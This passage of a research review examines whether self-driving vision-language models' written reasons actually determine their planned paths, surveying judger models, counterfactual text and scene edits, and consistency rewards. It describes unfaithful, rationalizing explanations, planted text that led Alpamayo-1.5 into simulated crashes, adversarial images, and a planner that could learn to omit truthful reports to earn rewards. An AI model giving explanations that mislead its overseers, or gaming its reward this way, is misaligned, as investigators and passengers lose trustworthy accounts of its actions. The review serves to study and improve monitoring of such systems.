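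The paper reports one clear limitation shared by the driver and the critic. The car must sometimes give way to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, but the model uses only the front camera in both stages, so the critic cannot correct the driver's failure to detect that vehicle.

A separate judge can have the same problem if it depends on the driver's perception. Gilpin's action monitor would approve driving on at a green light if the vision system had missed the pedestrian. In a later talk, *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin describes a design that compares monitors for different parts of the car, so detecting a pedestrian doesn't depend on the camera alone. Her example is a simulation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The vision system's labels are inconsistent, so its monitor recommends discounting them. The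 laser scanner's monitor reports a large moving object to avoid. Another module weighs the two, giving passenger safety the highest priority, and recommends that the car slow down and veer.

In CriticVLA, the critic and the driver share a model, but the critic receives the first path as a list of coordinates, just as it would receive a path from any other source. Most paths in its training data were distorted expert paths that the driver had never proposed. The critic therefore assesses the path rather than explaining why the driver chose it.

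### Deciding which rules apply

The yellow-light example shows how a fixed rule can condemn sensible driving. NVIDIA's *DriveJudge* addresses this problem by having a vision-language model decide which rules suit the scene, while ordinary programs measure how well the path satisfies them. It uses seven rules, covering collisions, time to a possible collision, lane keeping, driving direction, the drivable area, progress and comfort. The model receives four frames with the planned path drawn on them and marks each rule "Useful" or "Questionable". The score is

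S = Σₘ gₘ wₘ sₘ / Σₘ gₘ wₘ

where sₘ is the path's score on rule m, from 0 to 1, wₘ is the rule's weight and gₘ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a car moves partly into the opposite lane to pass a construction zone. It scores 0.2 for lane keeping, 0.5 for driving direction and 1 on the other five rules. With equal weights, the average over all seven rules is 5.7 / 7 = 0.81. If the model sets aside lane keeping and driving direction, the score is 1.

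To train and test the judger, NVIDIA's researchers looked for recordings in which human drivers had scored poorly on the rules. People then decided whether the driving was reasonable in each situation. They judged 15.3% of the resulting dataset's 33,577 two-second samples unreasonable.

| Judger | Telling reasonable from unreasonable driving (AUC) | Choosing the preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| All rules always applied (EPDMS) | 57.67 | 56.50% |
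| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 56.61 | 55.45% |
| DriveCritic, trained to compare two paths | – | 76.33% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.90 | 82.83% |

The AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50. Combining the model with rules seems to matter. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model to give scores directly, it reached 68.67, while a model of that size that selected rules reached 77.95. For the second test, GPT-4 proposed the preferred path in each pair and people checked its choice. The researchers removed about a quarter of the pairs because neither path was clearly better, so the 82.83% result applies only to the clearer cases.

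The training labels have a weakness because the annotators decided only whether the driving was reasonable, not which rules applied. If they approved a drive that scored below a threshold on some rule, the researchers labelled that rule as irrelevant. This makes sense for lane keeping beside a construction zone, but the procedure also covers the two collision rules, which the model's instructions describe as always critical. An approved drive that came too close to another car would teach the model to ignore the danger, even if the annotator had overlooked it.

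In another comparison, DriveJudge scored all eight planning models higher than EPDMS did. NVIDIA's researchers take this as a sign that current planners are better than the older metric suggests. The labels could also explain the higher scores, because the model learns from them only to drop rules on which a drive scored poorly, which raises the average. DriveJudge's agreement with human judgments is better evidence for its quality as a metric. Its use as a reward for training driving policies is left to future work.

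### Defensible actions and truthful reasons

All of these judgers assess whether an action can be defended, not why the policy took it. Stopping at a red light is defensible whether the policy reacted to the light, the car ahead or the junction. In 2026, researchers trained driving models using judgers that score explanations. These judgers may likewise reward the best defence of an action over the true reason for it.

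Verdicts can still reveal something about what causes a policy's actions if a judger assesses the policy in many scenes. Each of the three policies in the red-light example runs a red light or hits a stationary car in at least one other scene. A competent judger would reject these actions, and training on its verdicts could push all three policies toward stopping for both lights and cars. This training may remove a bad cause without anyone identifying it, but it would not remove a shortcut that always leads to defensible actions in the training scenes.

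Gilpin's monitors and *DriveJudge* can explain their verdicts fairly accurately. Gilpin's explanations come from the rules the monitor applied, and DriveJudge's score follows from the rules it selected, though not from any stated reason for selecting them. A passenger who hears such an explanation learns why the car's action was acceptable, but the explanation becomes a rationalization if the passenger takes it to be the car's reason for acting.

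A judger's verdict explains why the car acted only when the verdict changes the action. Suppose a planner proposes to drive on at a green light, Gilpin's monitor blocks the proposal because of a pedestrian, and the car waits. "Because there is a pedestrian in the road" is then a truthful reason, since the car would have driven on without the verdict. If the planner had already proposed to wait, the same sentence would show only that waiting was defensible. To tell these cases apart, an engineer or accident investigator would need a record of the original proposal as well as the verdict.

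## Tests of whether stated reasons determine the action, 2025 and 2026

A driving model that acts on its reasoning trace and one that ignores it can produce almost the same record, as models A and B did at the red light. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the text or the scene and compare the new path with the old one. Researchers first developed these counterfactual tests for language models that answer questions.

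### Tests from language-model research

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took the reasoning a language model had written before answering a multiple-choice question and cut it short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots to see how this affected the answers. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. Each test rules out one way reasoning can be unfaithful, so passing them all would not prove it faithful.

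Another test plants a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, uses this figure to warn that results depend on the method of measurement. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, and they classified 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% as faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled models' reasoning many times, the chance that at least one sample mentioned the hint rose to about 90% in some settings.

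Driving tests avoid part of this difficulty because a path can move by any distance, and that distance can be measured without a classifier. But someone still has to decide how far the path should have moved.

### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues propose that reasoning and planning are decoupled in driving models. They suggest that the reasoning text is a by-product of training, and that the path comes mainly from three text inputs they call priors: the car's current state, its recent motion and its navigation goal.

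Song and colleagues built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons with the driver's future path as input, so they are again rationalizations. The team trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on versions of the data with different parts removed. They scored the planned paths over three seconds, first against the recorded drive (open loop) and then in a simulation where the car follows its own plan but other traffic does not react (closed loop).

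| Trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasons and priors without past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasons did not change the score, but neither did removing the cameras (third row). A car cannot drive safely without seeing, so the third row reflects the benchmark as much as the models, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so the scores cannot show whether a model would use its reasons in a scene where they matter.

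A different objection, from Manalu and colleagues, is that comparing separately trained models does not show what any one of them does with its text. Song and colleagues did run a small test that edited the reasoning of a fixed model, although Manalu and colleagues say they did not. The test replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue to its path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A path that followed the wrong decision would usually have scored lower, so this supports the hypothesis. However, the score was still 92.36 when the images were replaced with a contradictory scene, and a model whose path depends so little on its camera images is not typical.

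Song and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from altering the priors. If an experimenter added a false sideways speed of 1 m/s to the stated motion of a car travelling at 10 m/s, a three-second plan that simply carried the error forward would end 3 metres to the side. With an error of this relative size, the model's endpoints moved on average 2.17 times that far, or about 6.5 metres in this example. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, the planned manoeuvre also changed sides, but in every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

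Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not help. However, they rewarded position, speed and correct formatting, but not agreement between text and path. NVIDIA does reward that agreement when training its Alpamayo models, so the hypothesis may hold for Song and colleagues' models but not for NVIDIA's.

### Editing a model's own reasons

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested four released models instead of training their own: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 (now called Alpamayo 1) and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text and had the model plan again from the edited version. They kept the camera images, past motion, instructions and random seed the same.

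The test used five kinds of edit. "Delete" removes the text, and "filler" replaces it with dots of the same length. The other three change the stated decision. "Swap" inserts the decision sentence from another scene, "negate" uses a fixed template to contradict the decision, and "mistake" has a language model rewrite it. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes an instruction to nudge right, with the truck on the left.

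A model may react to any change of wording, so Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit in a given scene is

Δ = d(edited) − d(paraphrased)

where d is the ADE between the new path and the path the model planned from its unedited text. ADE here measures how far a path moved, and says nothing about whether the driving got better or worse. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.7 metres.

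These distances can be compared with how far the path moves when the same model's cameras are blanked. For Alpamayo-1.5, blanking moved the path 3.28 metres, while a rewritten decision moved it 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did. The effect of the text was therefore about 19% of the effect of blanking.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Mistake | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
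| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

All figures are in metres. DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's own collection of recorded drives, supplied 349.

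AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. Deletion and filler moved their paths by an average of 15.65% of the blanking effect, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed the decision. AutoVLA counts twice in these averages because it ran on both datasets, but ORION alone shows the same pattern, at roughly 7.7% and 1.5%. The models may have reacted to the dots partly because they were strange input. Even so, if a model acted on its stated decision, reversing that decision should have moved its path much more.

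Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning moved its path by about half a metre or more, while deleting the text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The model can evidently plan without the sentence, yet a contradictory sentence still affects the plan. This makes sense if the text usually describes what the model would have done from the images alone. Deletion alone is therefore a poor test because, like Kim and Canny's causal filtering, it misses a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same action.

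Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three changes in meaning. The difference between the two Alpamayo models is consistent with reinforcement learning having strengthened the link between text and path, but the models also differ in other ways.

### How far the path should have moved

Blanking all the cameras is an extreme basis for comparison, since no car drives that way. Its effect also varies between models. The model keeps its record of past motion, so if it relies heavily on that record, blanking will change its output little, and any effect of the text will look large as a percentage. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that the text has a fifth of the influence of vision.

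A better yardstick would be how far the path would move if the model followed the edited text completely, which depends on the manoeuvre. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the edit changes "keep going" to "stop", braking at 2 m/s² would bring it to rest after 25 metres instead of letting it cover 64, and the ADE between the two paths would be about 13.5 metres. If the edit changed a half-metre nudge to the left into one to the right, the paths would never be more than a metre apart.

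An average of 0.639 metres could mean that the model almost fully followed a set of nudges or barely followed a set of stops. The endpoints moved by 2.09 metres on average, which is too much for half-metre nudges alone, so at least some paths must have changed in speed or made a larger turn. Separate results for speed and steering edits would show how much of each instruction the model followed, but Manalu and colleagues report only the combined figures.

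### When the text contradicts the cameras

A small effect may also be desirable, because the original decision usually suits the scene and a reversed one usually contradicts it. A good driver would ignore someone saying "the road is clear" when a lorry is stopped in the lane.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested this in the CARLA simulator by planting text in ORION and both Alpamayo models, first on empty roads and then, for Alpamayo-1.5, with real obstacles ahead. To check the procedure, they also planted each model's own unaltered text, which left the planned paths almost unchanged.

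On an empty road, a sentence telling Alpamayo-1.5 to stop for a stationary car shortened its planned travel over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Both changes were in the direction the sentence called for, which ADE would not show. When the car drove with the text inserted at every step, the effects accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind the unaltered run. Alpamayo-R1 shifted in the same direction, but only a third to a fifth as much.

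They then placed an obstacle on the road and kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. When the model used its own text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Runs in which the planted text caused a crash |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text overrides weak visual evidence but not strong visual evidence. They used only four runs per obstacle, and both Alpamayo models learned from real video, so the models may have interpreted the simulated images less well, which would exaggerate the influence of the text. But the result suggests a plausible explanation for Manalu and colleagues' averages, which may combine scenes where the text strongly affects the action with scenes where a large, obvious object makes the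 text irrelevant.

Unfamiliar images could explain the result for Alpamayo-1.5 but not for ORION, whose training data also came from CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues found that text about a red light made ORION plan to drive 0.22 metres further over three seconds. Text that had accompanied real braking shortened the plan by 0.43 metres, but the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42, and the single word "depicts" repeated to the same length shortened it by 0.82. The text therefore affects ORION's path, but not through its meaning. Manalu and colleagues found something similar with recorded scenes, where ORION responded no more to rewritten decisions than to paraphrases.

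The objection also does not show that the text is a faithful explanation. A model that follows its camera input whenever that input conflicts with its text may drive more safely, but in those scenes the text did not determine the action. An investigator who reads only the text cannot tell which scenes these are.

### Removing the object that the text names

Finding out whether the stated cause is a real one requires changing the scene rather than the text, for example by erasing the car given as the reason for stopping.

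Manalu and colleagues removed objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models had named in their reasoning. They outlined each object, filled in the background with an image-editing model, and checked that shadows and reflections were gone too, since the glow of tail-lights on the road could still reveal a removed car. They produced edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Each model then generated new reasoning and planned a new path.

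The new reasoning no longer mentioned the removed object, but the path did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Evidently, neither the truck nor the decision to go right was needed for that path.

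Manalu and colleagues compared the text and paths by inspection and give no rates, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. They also do not describe removing an irrelevant object for comparison, the control that made Oh and Lee's masking results so informative. The encouraging half of the finding, that the model updated its text, is weaker evidence than it may seem. The update shows that the model describes what its cameras show, but a model that was rationalizing would also stop mentioning a truck that had disappeared.

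### Stated and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues also took the scenes in which a model's unedited reasoning specified going left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | – |
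| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

ORION committed to a side too rarely to support a conclusion. The Alpamayo figures are close to chance, which appears to be a serious failure for models that NVIDIA designed to link reasons and actions.

The measure has a serious weakness because it uses the sideways position of the endpoint, and Manalu and colleagues describe no control for the curve of the road. Over a distance s, a bend of radius R moves a car sideways by roughly s² / 2R. A car that covers 64 metres on a bend with a radius of 500 metres ends about 4.1 metres to one side. If it also nudges half a metre left on a bend to the right, it still ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts a truthful statement as a contradiction. The endpoint can also miss a move left around a parked truck if the car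 is back in its lane before the 6.4 seconds are over.

Curves probably do not explain the whole result. If left and right bends were equally common in both groups, real nudges should still separate the two medians by up to a metre, but for Alpamayo-1.5 they are one centimetre apart. However, if bends scatter the endpoints over many metres, a difference of up to a metre could easily go undetected in 155 scenes. Measuring each path's offset from the centre line of its lane, at its widest point instead of its end, would be a much fairer test.

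AutoVLA's words match its driving best, but its high score needs the same caution. The model receives driving instructions, such as which way to turn, and these could shape both its words and its path. A separation of 7 metres suggests that many of its statements concern turns, where the side is easy to get right. Editing the stated decision moved the path only a little, which supports this reading and shows that the model's driving depends little on what its words mean.

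Nguyen and colleagues found the same reversal for speed. ORION's text matched its planned change of speed more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, although only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to what the text meant. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches were harmless, because it often braked early and was already crawling towards the obstacle while its text still called for slowing down.

### The same words with different paths

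In November 2026, Feng, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Say the Same, Act Differently* how much of Alpamayo-1.5's behaviour a person could predict from its text. They gave a separate language model, Qwen3-14B, only the written reason from each of 1,181 recorded scenes and had it predict whether the planned path would bring the car to a stop within 6.4 seconds.

The predictions were right in 84.3% of scenes. Only 24.5% of the plans came to rest, so always guessing that the car would continue would have been right in 75.5%, and the text added about nine points. This small gain understates how informative the text was, because 63.6% of the plans that the reader expected to stop did so, while only 5.8% of those it expected to continue stopped.

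But the stated reasons often did not determine the action. The 1,181 scenes shared only 258 different reasons, and in 36.9% of scenes the same reason also appeared elsewhere with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, about keeping distance to the vehicle directly ahead, occurred in 245 scenes, with planned distances from 10 to 208 metres. It is not false in any of them. A car keeping its distance must stop behind a stationary lorry but should keep going behind a moving one. Most of this looks like the incompleteness that Zaman and Srivastava describe, and a passenger might not mind it. An investigator would, because they could not tell from the stated reason what the car was about to do.

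Feng and colleagues agree with Manalu and colleagues that the text does not determine the path, but they differ on how much a reader can learn from it. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's text gives almost no information about which side the path ends on, whereas it clearly gives some about stopping. Both can be true because steering and speed are separate parts of a plan, and the road's curve affects only the steering measurement. Neither result shows what caused the path, since the text and the path draw on the same images.

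Feng and colleagues also show that deliberately altering camera images can make the planned path dangerous without changing a word of the written reason. They conclude that a safety monitor has to check the planned action itself. Mismatches also occur without an attacker. Foutter and colleagues ran a human study of Alpamayo's reasoning for *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). They also observed that Alpamayo-1.5 did not slow down even though its stated reasoning was that it would yield.

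### Correcting mistaken reasons

Most edits in these tests make the stated reasons worse. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues corrected them instead, which largely avoids the objection that a model should ignore false statements. Mistakes are common enough to make correction worthwhile, since Claude Opus 5, used as a judge, rated 24% of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons as wrong about either the scene or what to do. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and Kodate (2026) found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on causal questions than general-purpose models with the same language backbone.

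Karnik and colleagues kept Alpamayo-1.5 frozen and trained a second model to estimate, from the camera images and the words written so far, whether a reason would be correct. When the estimate fell too low, the second model steered the choice of the next word. The share of correct reasons rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was about to turn left and wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the text with a correct reason to stop, the planned trajectory slowed towards a stop. Its average displacement error (ADE) from the recorded trajectory, taking the best of six samples, fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

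A further test used 888 simulated drives built from real recordings. In the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the recorded path, steering the text cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%, or 14 fewer collisions. Across all 888 drives, the steered car stayed closer to the recorded paths, but the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

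This is good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's text can affect its driving, because the second model could influence the car only through the text. Karnik and colleagues' check on braking is less convincing. They report that the total loss of speed after statements about braking grew from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s, but steering also produced 2.2 times as many such statements, so the loss per statement grew by only about 27%.

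The same method did not improve task completion on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Steering raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the share of tasks completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 tasks, the model succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning and in 90 when gibberish replaced it, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepThinkVLA had received reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning, so such training does not guarantee that the reasoning determines the actions.

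Karnik and colleagues' driving results fit Manalu and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, but fit less well with Manalu and colleagues' overall description of the coupling as weak. The two studies measured different things. An average shift of 0.639 metres is small, but in a few difficult scenes a shift of about that size can make the difference between a collision and a near miss. Nguyen and colleagues' obstacle tests suggest that text may also have more influence when it agrees with the images than when it contradicts them. Comparing true and false edits of equal size in the same scenes could test this.

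### The manoeuvre and its cause

Nearly all the edits that moved Alpamayo-1.5's path changed the stated manoeuvre, and so did the corrected reason at the yellow arrow. These results show that the model may carry out the manoeuvre stated in its text, but not that it does so for the reason given.

Two of the sentences Nguyen and colleagues planted can be roughly compared, because both were instructions for Alpamayo-1.5 to stop for something blocking the lane and differed only in whether it was a pedestrian or a stationary car. On one empty road, the pedestrian sentence shortened the two-second plan by 0.35 metres and the car sentence by 0.39. On another, both shortened it by 0.33 metres. The word "stop" probably caused most of the shortening. However, neither object was there, so the scene gave the model no basis for treating the two sentences differently.

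A sharper test would use a scene with two real causes in different places, such as a speed bump 20 metres ahead and a tight bend at 60 metres. The experimenter would plant "slow down for the speed bump" in one run and "slow down for the bend" in the other. Both sentences would be true, so the camera images would contradict neither. If the car began to slow at the same point both times, the named cause would have had no visible effect on its speed.

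## Training a policy to act as it says, 2026

Editing a model's text can show that its words and its driving are loosely connected, but it does not tighten the connection. In 2026, two groups tried to do that through training. Foutter and colleagues, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July), reward a driving model when its description of the scene, its reason, its manoeuvre and its path all fit together. Zhang, Shum and Breckon, in *Commit2Drive* (November), train the planner to carry out stated decisions.

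### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. NVIDIA had already rewarded Alpamayo when its path matched the manoeuvre it had written, but a text can name the right manoeuvre and still misdescribe the road. To test whether the reasons improve along with the paths, Foutter and colleagues ran versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator compared both texts with the camera image and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the driver's, both along the road and to the side.

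Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the newer text, but it also improved where the annotator preferred the older text and where neither text fitted the road. When the older and newer texts were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether they were well or poorly grounded. The older version had better paths in only one group of scenes, where the text had changed and neither text fitted the road.

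Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasons and paths inconclusive, which seems right. They split 200 scenes into six groups of about 33, so a win rate near 50% in one group has a standard error of almost nine points. The path can also improve without the stated reason improving. "Slow down for the car ahead" can accompany a clumsy stop or a smooth one, and reinforcement learning may have improved only the braking. The study is therefore a warning against judging a model's reasons by its driving, but it can't show that the reasons have no effect on the path.

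### Five checks along a chain

The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained takes a camera image o and produces, in order, a description z₁ of the scene, a justification z₂, a manoeuvre z₃ and a path a. The manoeuvre is a pair of labels from a short list, one for speed and one for steering. The path has 24 points and covers six seconds. At the red light, the planner might describe a junction with a red light and a stationary car, write that it must wait because the light is red, choose "stop" and "lane keeping", and plan a path that comes to rest.

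In the ideal case, each step depends only on the step before it:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if changing one step can alter the path only through the steps that follow. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the image shows. Model B from the earlier red-light example fails this condition because it stops regardless of what it has written.

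A planner that followed the chain literally would drive poorly, because the labels allow fewer than a hundred combinations, and "stop, lane keeping" does not give the distance to the stop line or the bend of the road. Foutter and colleagues' planner still has access to the image when it generates the path. The chain is therefore a standard they hold the output to, and the network itself is structured differently.

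Testing a policy against this standard requires editing its text and observing the path, which they consider impractical to optimize directly. They check instead whether the parts of each output fit together:

1. The description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path does what the justification claims.

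The last check compares the justification directly with the path, because both can fit the manoeuvre without fitting each other. Suppose the justification requires hard braking, the manoeuvre is "yield" and the path slows slightly. "Yield" fits both the justification and the path, but the path does not include hard braking.

The check on the justification is weaker than its definition suggests. The instructions for labelling the training data tell the judge to ignore the written description and compare the justification with the image. If the description left out a pedestrian and the justification relied on that pedestrian, both would probably pass, even though the justification does not follow from the description.

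### Pinocchio and its reward

The aim is to drive as accurately as possible while keeping every kind of inconsistency rare:

maximize E[ −ADE ], subject to P(check k passes) ≥ 1 − εₖ for each of the five checks

With εₖ at 0.05, for example, the description would have to fit the image in at least 95% of outputs. During training the planner writes far too many outputs for people to check, so Foutter and colleagues trained a judger, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability cₖ that an output passes check k. They then turned the constraints into a reward:

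r = −ADE + Σₖ log cₖ + r_format

The format term is 1 for output with the required structure and −10 for anything else. Because of the logarithm, one very low probability reduces the reward more than several slightly lowered ones. If Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, they contribute 5 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.53. If it gives one of them 0.1 instead, the sum is −2.72. Fixing that one inconsistency would raise the planner's reward by about 2.2, as much as bringing its path 2.2 metres closer to the recorded one, so the reward for consistency is substantial at these weights.

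Pinocchio is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 labelled outputs. A quarter of them were annotations that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives, and another quarter were the planner's own outputs before reinforcement learning. For the third quarter, the researchers replaced one part of each record with the same part from another scene. For the rest, Gemini added one contradiction to each record, such as describing a crossing vehicle as parked.

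Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every check in every record, using the camera image, a bird's-eye plot of the path and a speed chart. Four people labelled 100 of the records for comparison, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases) of 87%. It did worst on the two checks that require comparing text with an image, the justification (78%) and the description (81%).

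### Necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues offer a proof that a mechanistically faithful policy must pass all five checks. They assume a perfect judge and define

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

where Rₖ is 1 if check k passes and 0 if it fails. The proof begins with neighbouring steps. In a faithful policy each step comes only from the one before it, so the later step realizes the meaning of the earlier one and the judge passes the pair. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can influence the path only through the manoeuvre, so whatever the path contains still goes back to the justification and that pair passes too. All five factors are then 1, and so is F, for every output the policy can produce. It follows that a policy which fails a check is not mechanistically faithful.

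The weak step in the proof is treating "comes from" as if it meant "agrees with". A policy could always turn left after writing "turn right" and right after writing "turn left". Its written manoeuvre would fully control its path, satisfying the causal definition, but any sensible judge would fail it because the two don't match. The proof avoids this problem by defining consistency as traceability, meaning that the information in a later step must come from the earlier one. Pinocchio's labels instead measure whether a reader would find that the two steps agree.

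A truthful report of a mistake can also fail. Suppose a policy mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that there is a pedestrian in the road, and brakes for that reason. An accident investigator would want this text, but it doesn't match the image, so the reward discourages the planner from writing it. Better perception would remove both the mistake and the penalty. But the planner could also avoid the penalty by still braking and leaving the pedestrian out of the text, if it found another acceptable reason to give.

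Consistency checks can expose some false explanations, but as Foutter and colleagues state, passing them does not prove an explanation true. A policy can write a perfectly consistent trace and still compute its path some other way. In the scene with a red light and a stationary car ahead, all three policies from the first section could write the same trace about the red light and pass every check, though the stated reason would be true of only one.

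### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, starting from the same supervised model each time. One reward depended only on path accuracy. For another, a general vision-language model without special training graded each output from 0 to 5 against a reference that included the recorded path and Gemini's reasoning.

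| | Before reinforcement learning | Path accuracy only | General model as judge | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 6.117 m | 4.169 m | 4.282 m | 4.324 m |
| Passed all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification is supported | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
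| Path fits manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, but its ADE was 3.7% higher than with training on path accuracy alone. Its advantage came from the two checks that involve the path. The general judge did better on the checks that involve the image, perhaps because it had a reference description to compare with, while Pinocchio relied on its own weaker reading of the scene. On held-out American scenes, Pinocchio's overall lead over the general judge shrank from 3.9 to 2.4 points.

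Rewarding only path accuracy, without assessing the text, raised overall consistency by 15.7 points, nearly half of Pinocchio's 33.7-point gain. A likely explanation is that the planner learned its reasons from annotations of sensible driving, so they fit better when it drives more sensibly. The text and path can therefore come to agree without either controlling the other.

Two further rewards come closer to testing control. One compares the probability of the planned path with and without the planner's own text, and rewards the planner when the text makes the path more likely. Consistency fell to 25.0%, slightly below the starting point. The formula may be part of the reason. The reward is tanh(10 × the gain in log probability), so a total gain of 0.3 over all 24 points already gives more than 99% of the maximum, and almost any text that hints at the path is enough to reach that, whether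 or not it is true.

For the other reward, Foutter and colleagues replace the text with reasoning for a different manoeuvre and reward the planner if its original path becomes less likely. Manalu and colleagues used similar edits as a test. Overall consistency was 43.9%, about the same as with a reward for path accuracy alone. But the comparison is unfair to this reward, because the grader measures how well the text and path fit, while the reward was meant to make the path depend on the text. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the text of their trained planners to see which followed it, so the planner with the most consistent traces may not be the one that relies on them most.

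Another reason for caution is that Gemini wrote the reasons the planner first learned from, labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad reason, Pinocchio will learn to accept it too, the planner will earn rewards for writing it, and Gemini will grade it as consistent. The comparison with four human annotators used records made before reinforcement learning, so it could not detect habits the planner learned from the reward.

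### Hazards added to 66 scenes

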